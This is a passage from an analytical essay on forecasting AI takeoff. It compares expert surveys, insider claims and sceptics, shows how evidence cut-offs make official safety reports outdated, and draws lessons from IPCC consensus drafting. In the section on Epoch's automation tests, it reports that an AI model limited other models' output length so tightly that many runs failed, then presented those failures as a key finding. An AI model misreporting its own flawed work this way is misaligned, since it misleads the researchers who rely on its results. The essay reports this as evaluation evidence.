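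*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no scenario to choose. Murphy and colleagues describe the same scenario as a plateau near current abilities. The experts who answered may also have interpreted it differently, in which case their percentages refer to different futures.

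*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AGI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To qualify, a system had to be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

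| Question, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | — |
| Year in which AI reaches an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040, where 8 is like electricity and 9 like agriculture | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

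The year 2050 and Shane Legg's 50% chance by 2028 refer to different levels of AI. Legg was forecasting a system that could do what an ordinary person can, while the 2050 date is for one that beats the best professionals at every desk job. Such a system would come later, possibly well into a takeoff, and most panellists would then have to agree that it had arrived. None of the questions in the table is about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other, so a panellist could answer 2050 and expect that step to take three months.

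The panel isn't a neutral standard for judging insiders' optimism, because its own median forecasts have been too low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, nearly the level that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss in the round of November and December 2025. The median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed. Test scores may rise well before AI can run a research project, but these misses are a reason not to assume by default that the group expecting slower progress is right.

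Other surveys show how much forecasts depend on who answers. Epoch AI collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 mainly from people who claimed some experience in the field, most of them with five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. This milestone was at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, since it apparently included physical work, but the median forecast for it was about twenty years earlier.

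Broad surveys of AI researchers have shifted too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. It is unclear whether researchers were responding to new evidence, because forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and 2047 was 24 years away. Regular surveys of the same people should help to show whether new evidence or this tendency explains the shift.

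### The case that insiders overrate AI

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version of the sceptical view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes far longer because firms have to reorganise their work and, in areas such as medicine, people have to establish that a system is safe. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

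On this view, insiders work where change is fastest, see new methods succeed, and wrongly assume that the rest of the economy will follow at the same pace. That is a good reason to discount their forecasts about jobs or growth. It bears less directly on takeoff, which concerns how capable AI becomes, not how widely people use it. The argument counts against a fast takeoff only if AI can't become much more capable without slow feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the knowledge AI lacks comes only from such experience. That is plausible for running a hospital but less so for making a training run more efficient, because a company can test that on its own computers.

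Their later writing narrows the disagreement. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined the *AI 2027* team in listing points of agreement, including that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is near.

Insiders may also misjudge how much AI helps with research. In a METR trial from 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own open-source projects when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The programmers' error is still relevant because insiders often support claims about research automation with their own sense of working faster.

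Epoch AI ran a more recent check by giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics against the standards for human employees. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the tested models' output length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

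A month earlier, OpenAI's leaders had described the same model very differently. When the model launched, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman said AGI was here and that Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated research intern he had been waiting for. Brockman's remark is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result. Pachocki's fits the result better, since supervisors expect to check an intern's work and catch errors like the one with the output limit.

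*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a second round, none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), also from Epoch, used a separate test called InnovationEval and concluded from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

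These failures are consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI writes over 80% of its code, because writing code and deciding what is worth trying are different parts of research. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed drew a similar distinction, often expecting ideas and judgement to be harder to automate than execution. Epoch's results therefore count against the boldest claims by company leaders much more than against the views of the company researchers in those interviews.

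Epoch's tasks may also understate what AI can do inside an AI company. AI does best on clearly defined work, such as making a model train faster, where a computer can check the result, whereas a person has to judge by eye whether a chart communicates well. AI can also go quickly from failing at a task to doing it routinely. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

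AI still matches professionals on only a small share of paid projects, but that share has risen steeply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) compares AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with that of paid professionals. The share of projects on which AI did at least as well rose from 2.5% when the test began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Sceptics can cite the low success rate, and insiders its sixfold rise.

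### What insiders can reply

Outside tests like Epoch's cover released models, so to an insider they describe the past. Outsiders given early access have sometimes been impressed. Latent Space tried Astra before its launch and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), an academic's account of using that model before its release, calls it "almost" AGI but describes important areas where it falls well behind people. These impressions are closer to the insiders' view than Epoch's failed tasks might suggest. However, they are less systematic than Epoch's tests, and early testers depend on the companies for future access.

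Some insiders also give warnings that go against their employers' commercial interest. By signing the September 2026 paper, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic asked governments to consider putting auditors inside AI companies and preparing ways to pause work in data centres. These measures could stop the signatories' own experiments. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss than a vague warning, which could serve to advertise the product's power or to encourage regulation that established firms can bear more easily than new ones. The company staff who expressed alarm to Field and colleagues had even less to gain, because nobody outside the study would know who they were.

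Former staff no longer take instructions from an employer, but they still have other motives. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, and their reputations now depend partly on that scenario. One of them is a former OpenAI researcher, and others have backgrounds in AI safety and forecasting. A sincere forecast can also be wrong. A researcher who gives up money to issue a warning has shown that they believe it, but they may have picked up the belief from colleagues who all think alike.

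Insiders' evidence is strongest on what AI already does inside their companies and what those companies will probably release in the next few months. If an official assessment contradicts insiders on these points, its writers need a good reason, but they should also ask for data that outsiders can check. Insiders have a much smaller advantage in judging the speed of a takeoff. Even the paper that Pachocki and Clark signed takes its central estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, neither of whom works at a leading AI company. Official writers can examine the same estimates and reach a different conclusion without ignoring anything that only insiders know.

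## How publication delay and evidence rules shape what reports say

Official assessments have an evidence cut-off and rely on published evidence, while an insider making a forecast faces neither constraint. When AI improves quickly, the cut-off makes the assessments' figures too low, by an amount readers can estimate with simple arithmetic. The reliance on published evidence excludes much of the best data on AI research automation, and outsiders cannot be sure which way those data point.

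### From a company's test to a minister's desk

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of research work done with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues cited the figure the same month. An annual official report can also use it from then on, but drafting, review and revision delay publication. If the third *International AI Safety Report* keeps to the calendar of the second, it will come out in February 2027, when the August figure is six months old. A minister who reads that edition just before the next one appears will be reading a figure from eighteen months earlier.

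Findings about time horizons take longer to reach reports because they first go through METR. Fox, a core writer of the safety report, calls METR's chart a key reference for it in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff give each model six attempts at each of more than a hundred software tasks and check whether it cheated, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. They publish a horizon only once the model is public, and they skip some models for lack of capacity. In May 2026 they had no published figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The delay is often longer when counted from a model's first use inside its company.

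The first safety report was finished on 5 December 2024 and published eight weeks later, on 29 January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, was planned from February to July 2025. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, a little over two months after the cut-off.

Two months between the newest evidence and publication is quick for a text with more than 100 contributors. Most of the delay comes afterwards, because readers wait a year for the next edition. By then, the newest evidence in the old edition is about fourteen months old.

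### How far an old figure falls short

If a measure doubles every T months, a figure L months old is too low by a factor of 2^(L/T). L is counted from the date of the measurement, not the date of the report that quotes it. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. With a doubling time of seven months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^1.7, or about 3.3.

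The safety report gives a time horizon of 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate. The table sets that figure against METR's published measurements.

| Date | Event | Horizon at 50% success | Multiple of 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | METR adds GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.9 |
| End of November 2025 | Evidence cut-off for the report | 2.5 hours | 1 |
| 19 December 2025 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.9 |
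| February 2026 | Report published | 2.5 hours | 1 |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 4.8 |
| 8 May 2026 | METR adds Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 6.4 |

When the report came out, its figure was already about half the best public one. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in late November, just before the cut-off, but METR published the model's horizon in December, just after. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses that horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its opening example. At an 80% success rate, the report's figure was 20 to 30 minutes, while the figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, six to nine times as long.

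No equally firm figure exists for December 2026. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks, and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. Extrapolating from the May value at that rate gives roughly 54 hours by December.

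The doubling time in a report can also go out of date, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a civil servant in May 2026 had adjusted the 2.5 hours for five months of delay, using the report's doubling time of seven months. They would have got about 4 hours, when METR's latest measurement was at least 16. Even a four-month doubling time would have given only about 6.

A reader who knows the date of an old horizon and the right trend can largely correct for its age by extending the trend, but an outdated doubling time makes the whole forecast wrong. Going from 2.5 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about six doublings, which is three and a half years at seven months per doubling, two years at four months, and eighteen months at three.

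The seven-month figure, more exactly 196 days, is METR's (2026) estimate from models going back to 2019, so it includes slower years. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after growth in its own capabilities index did. In October 2025, the safety report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, also pointed to a faster trend. Their article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cited a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which implies a doubling time of little more than four months. A cautious writer has a reason to prefer the longer record, since a few unusual models can distort a trend measured over seven months, but in this case the longer record gave too slow a rate.

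The horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of this kind affects old and new models alike, so we can be more confident about how far a report has fallen behind than about either of the horizons we compare.

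The same multiple in task length can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding task AI can complete reliably rose in a year from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. Most of that rise falls in the range where difficulty barely changes, so the tripling probably overstates the underlying progress. The increase from 2.5 to 16 hours lies in the range where difficulty climbs steadily, so each doubling represents a real gain in ability.

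Scores on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, changed even more. The safety report gives a best score of about 25%, the same as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had given in October 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The staleness formula has to be applied to the odds of solving a problem rather than to the percentage, because a score of 25% can double only twice before reaching 100%. The odds rose from about 1:3 to nearly 16:1, a factor of 47. That is five and a half doublings in about eleven months, or one every two months.

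A reader of the February report would have badly underestimated AI's ability in mathematics, but not necessarily its ability to run a research programme. Computers can check answers in mathematics, as they can in coding, so companies can train models by rewarding correct solutions. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

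### Evidence that stays inside companies

Even more recent benchmark scores would leave out the evidence that matters most for takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. CSET found that published evidence of this kind comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". A synthesis of published work therefore depends on what each company chooses to disclose.

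Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Their estimate covers only progress on well-specified tasks, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4.

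METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up its competitors. Official writers can quote the factor of two, but they cannot check the reasoning behind it or judge whether 1.3 is more likely than 3. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to keep a technique secret the more it speeds up research.

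When companies do publish internal figures, experts disagree about what they mean. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with the Mythos model, and estimated that overall AI progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a much lower guess, that people working about five times as fast would be enough. By that guess, a fourfold gain would nearly suffice. Code output is also hard to interpret. METR (2026) suggested that AI may write wordier code than people do, that much of the extra code may have little value, and that some researchers may be producing it because they enjoy it.

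CSET had explored such disagreements in July 2025 at a closed, day-and-a-half workshop for people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. The participants repeatedly misunderstood one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. CSET sorted these ideas into four models, and Anthropic's 26% figure is consistent with all four.

In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of research and multiplies productivity slightly at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, so 26% is an early point on the way to an explosion. In another, AI also takes over a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, which CSET names after Amdahl's law in computing, the tasks that AI cannot do limit how fast research can go. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at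 their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's factor of two is higher, perhaps because AI also helps with the other 74%. In the last, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain essential even if AI takes over everything they do today.

CSET doubted that new data would settle the matter because each camp can explain away an awkward result. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software that somebody will soon fix. If AI then automates more tasks, the first group can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check. Official writers and insiders might therefore still disagree even with full access to Anthropic's data.

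### Attempts to shorten the delay

The simplest remedy for publication delay is a late addition. On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after work on the first safety report had ended, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were far above earlier scores in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a chair's note to the report, describing the results as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate. Ministers therefore had the most relevant news within six weeks. But the chapters still described AI as it was before o3, and readers had to work out for themselves which passages were no longer accurate.

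In October 2025 Bengio's team began publishing Key Updates, short reports between the annual editions. The first covered the spread of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models had been a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October, Bengio and colleagues wrote, millions of people used them every day. If a figure doubles every four months, the last edition's value is too low by a factor of almost five when an update replaces it nine months later. The updates still leave out unpublished evidence, because their writers have no special access to the companies.

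Government institutes can learn about a model before the public does by testing it before release. In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. But such tests may come months after the company's own researchers started using the model. An international synthesis can use the results only if the institute publishes them, and governments sometimes keep them secret.

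METR has shown that outsiders can see more of what happens inside AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first *Frontier Risk Report* drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily, and on private information about how the companies used them. Such access does not remove the publication delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public learned of this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

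Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. CSET adds the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. With regular reports, official writers could at least follow one measure over time instead of comparing whatever figures each company had chosen to publish, though the reports would not show which of CSET's four models was right.

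### The case for waiting

Many people would say that a synthesis should wait for public evidence. Governments that distrust one another can accept the safety report partly because they can trace its claims to public evidence, and early figures often need correcting. On 3 March 2026, less than two weeks after adding Opus 4.6, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its horizon estimates. Unpublished internal evidence can also be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) considered the results little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. A synthesis that repeated Anthropic's reassuring conclusion would have given official backing to a poor argument.

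Figures from inside companies can also make progress look slower than public tests do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and compares AI with a skilled newcomer, whereas company staff judge AI on untidy projects they know well. Still, an official writer who updated the horizon with the staleness formula and presented the result as a description of everyday research would have badly exaggerated AI's abilities.

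Removing cut-offs and review panels would not have kept the forecasts current either. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast on a personal blog, with no cut-off or review panel, that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

Bengio and colleagues leave policymakers to resolve the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early and waiting for proof, but their evidence rules influence that choice. The report omits findings that nobody has published or confirmed, so a minister who reads only the report will tend to wait. The next edition or Key Update can correct these omissions in time if AI improves steadily, but perhaps not during a fast takeoff.

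The most telling evidence may also arrive last. CSET ranks research skills from engineering, through running experiments, to generating ideas and setting strategy, and knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Progress in those two might not show up in data until shortly before AI could do all of the research. Waiting for published proof is a sound rule for describing what AI can do today, but it cannot give much warning of a fast takeoff. To give that warning, a synthesis has to report what experts think is possible before anyone can confirm it, as Bengio and colleagues do by including a 2030 scenario in which progress accelerates. Despite their disagreements, CSET's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparations should start now.

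## How joint drafting and expert review affect strong claims

Even writers with up-to-date evidence may describe a fast takeoff more mildly in an official report than in private, because other people comment on their wording before publication. The drafting rules determine how much those people can change. The best-known rules are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. When the UK government announced the guiding principles for the *International AI Safety Report*, it said bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them, but it did not copy the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which governments approve the text.

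### Who can change a sentence

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's chapters over several years and answer comments from outside experts and governments. They also draft a short summary for policymakers, the part that most ministers and journalists read. Delegates from the member governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them, but must reach consensus on each sentence of the summary. One government can therefore hold up a sentence until the meeting weakens or drops it. The scientists attend and can reject changes that contradict their chapters, so a government can remove a true statement more easily than it can insert a false one.

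At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments approving a report's summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The information stayed in the longer report. This shows that line-by-line approval can remove accurate material, but it is weak evidence that approval softens alarming forecasts, because the dispute was about which countries were responsible for emissions.

No government approves the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first edition, gives the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. For the second edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the panel of government nominees. Bengio and colleagues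 state that the nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team adopted comments where it thought them appropriate. Any reviewer can therefore ask for a softer sentence, but only the writers can make the change, and Bengio can overrule them.

The nominees may still have more influence than this suggests. Under the 2024 rules, the chair should seek consensus among them before deciding alone. The rules also make the secretariat, which the British government hosts, responsible for collating the nominees' comments, coordinating the resulting edits and advising on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. A writer who expects comments from more than thirty nominees may choose wording that none of them will contest, so the nominees can affect the text without asking for a change.

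According to the United Nations, the 40 members of its AI panel had full discretion over the content of their preliminary report, so governments had no formal power to remove a sentence from it either. The report carries a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point, so a single objector cannot block one. It is unclear whether ten objectors could, because "broad consensus" has no stated threshold. The disclaimer also somewhat weakens the strong claims that remain, because readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members believe any one of them.

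The UN panel could have had much closer political supervision. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could revise the wording of reports to win political support, with a two-thirds vote for each amendment. The council would also have approved the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. In a council of 30, softening a sentence would take 20 votes, so a lone objector would have less power than at the IPCC. However, any 11 members could block the whole report until the writers softened it.

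### How the climate panel's forecasts turned out

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), a short commentary in *Science*, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued against drafting by consensus because the search for agreement draws attention to the expected outcome. They argued that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers and overlook outcomes that are less likely but much worse. They wanted the IPCC to spend less effort on showing agreement, which it had already achieved on the basic science, and more on exploring what its authors did not know.

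Oppenheimer also co-wrote the fullest study of the question, so the two works are not independent. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. They also drew on open-ended interviews from 2008 to 2011 with scientists who studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

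Their clearest example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites and tide gauges measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, at least 65% faster. A 2009 review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, found a rise of 3.4 millimetres a year over 15 years, about 80% above past projections, but it used largely the same data, so it adds little independent support.

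Other comparisons were less one-sided. In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr. checked earlier IPCC reports and found that sea level had risen faster than two of three reports had forecast, but more slowly than the first report's median forecast. The first report had also predicted too much warming, while the next three, taken together, were about right. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were slightly stronger than those of a later group of ten experts with a wide range of views. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* quotes Alexis Berg, a Harvard climate researcher, who objects that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The record supports the claim that the IPCC underestimated some important effects, especially sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice, but not the claim that it underestimated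 climate change in general.

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection is the most instructive case. By then, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had indicated. The authors could have used the models anyway with a warning, published several rough estimates side by side, or called their total a probable lower limit. Instead, they calculated the contributions they understood, such as the expansion of warming water, and assumed that ice-sheet flow would stay roughly constant until 2100. This produced a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

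Several IPCC authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. They may be right, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that it is too early to know whether the range was too low. Brysse and colleagues attribute the decision to how the IPCC handles uncertainty and to the particular scientists who worked on the problem, not to the governments that later approved the summary. They also suspect that the bias towards less drama is stronger in groups than in individuals, but they did not test this.

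Interviews can reveal whether authors privately expected worse than they published, which comparisons with observations cannot. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many recent IPCC scenarios the scientists' "best guess" had been worse than the figure in the report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's impressions, collected by researchers looking for such a bias, but they describe the kind of softening that critics suspect in AI reports.

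Scientists also remember what happened to colleagues who raised a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". NASA's chemistry had been sound, and in 2011 an ozone hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years did form over the Arctic.

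The IPCC has also overstated a danger. A chapter of its 2007 assessment said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high if warming continued at the same rate. The authors had taken the date from a report by an environmental group, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, queried the passage, but the authors left the date in. Because the claim was in a long chapter and not in the summary, it did not go through line-by-line approval by governments, the strictest check. The IPCC withdrew it in January 2010. One error does not cancel out a pattern of underestimates, but it shows that scientists' usual caution did not keep a dramatic, badly sourced claim out of an IPCC assessment.

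### Which climate findings apply to AI reports

Neither of the two international AI reports goes through line-by-line approval, so approval cannot explain any softening of their claims. But the 2007 authors chose to leave out faster ice flow, and a writing team with full discretion could make a similar choice.

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues project that AI will complete software tasks that take people several days by 2030 if time horizons keep growing at the current rate. They describe how automating AI research could speed up progress but leave this feedback out of their projection, just as the IPCC left faster ice flow out of its range. A minister will probably remember "several days by 2030" better than the caveats. The comparison with the IPCC is imperfect because the projection also leaves out things that would slow AI down, such as shortages of data or electricity, so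 we cannot assume that the number is too low.

The IPCC found a better way to handle the ice sheets in 2021. Governments approved, line by line, a summary in which scientists said they could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The authors labelled this low confidence and kept it separate from their main range. A worst case can therefore pass a review this strict if the writers say plainly how little they know about it. Bengio and colleagues could likewise describe a takeoff that ends before 2030 and label it speculative.

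Fear of crying wolf probably affects academics who write about AI too, as the PhD student's remark to Field and colleagues about crackpots suggests. Brysse and colleagues also blame values they think scientists in general share, such as objectivity and restraint, which make a dramatic claim feel unprofessional. AI researchers presumably share them. Only one proposed cause is specific to the earth sciences, where geologists preferred gradual explanations to catastrophic ones for more than a century. AI researchers have no such tradition, and many have seen their own forecasts turn out too low, which gives them a reason to worry about understating.

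The glacier error is at least as relevant. Official AI reports depend on recent work that often has not been peer reviewed. Bengio (2024) openly accepts this in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* because the field moves so fast. Like an IPCC chapter, the whole of such a report goes through expert review but not line-by-line negotiation by governments. This makes it easier for a strong claim to get through, even one with a poor source.

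Wider agreement does not always produce milder wording, since the UN report is no milder than the safety report on AI research automation. Both cite the research engineering benchmark on which AI agents did better than people only at the shorter tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence "mixed" and stressed that it did not account for the obstacles in real research. In July, the United Nations pointed out that AI had improved since the tests and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The forty members also agreed on a main finding that the field is advancing towards "self-improving systems", with no "might" or "could". The later date may account for some of the difference. The members may also have found it easier to agree on a direction than on a speed, since they gave no year or probability for such systems.

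### Four scenarios without probabilities

Bengio and colleagues list four scenarios for 2030, from a stall to an acceleration, and call all of them plausible. This list could understate how likely one co-author thinks acceleration is and overstate it for another. For example, a minister with no other information might give each scenario 25%, which would be too low for a co-author who privately puts acceleration at 60% and too high for one who puts it at 5%.

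The error can change a decision. Suppose an emergency plan costs £1 billion and would prevent £2.5 billion of damage if progress accelerated. A minister who puts the chance of acceleration at 25% would expect a benefit of about £0.6 billion and reject the plan, but at 60% the expected benefit would be £1.5 billion, more than the plan costs. If the plan would prevent £10 billion of damage instead, the minister would expect a benefit of £2.5 billion and pay for it, while the sceptical writer, at 5%, would expect only £0.5 billion and refuse.

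Reporting an average would not solve the problem. If four writers put the probability at 60% and six put it at 5%, the average is 27%, which is close to the minister's guess but far from what any writer believes. The minister would be better off knowing that the writers had split into two camps, because new evidence might soon show which camp was right.

The minister's 25% also depends on how the writers divide the future into scenarios. If they merged the stall and the slowdown, three scenarios would remain and acceleration would get 33%. If they split acceleration into a version that reaches human level in 2030 and one that goes far beyond it, the two together would get 40%. The evidence would be the same in each case. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence, and it is strongest when people know little about the subject. A takeoff completed before 2030 is not on the list, so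 a reader who relies on the list gives it no chance.

Real readers may not divide the probability evenly. Some will treat the first and last scenarios as extremes and give them perhaps 10% each, so the list will understate the views of anyone who thinks acceleration is more likely than that. Others will notice that the executive summary links dramatic acceleration to AI speeding up AI research, which is already happening to some degree, and choose a higher figure. The writers cannot control these guesses while they use words like "plausible" and "could", which fit almost any probability above zero. The IPCC uses a fixed scale for this reason, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

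The writers could have published their disagreement instead of leaving the numbers out. They had good reason not to give a single probability, because they disagreed and one figure would have suggested knowledge they did not have. But in the same section they did publish a disagreement, quoting separate estimates from AI forecasting experts and superforecasters of the chance of a threefold speed-up. They could have asked the same groups about the four scenarios, or asked their own contributors anonymously and printed the range.

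### What changed between the editions

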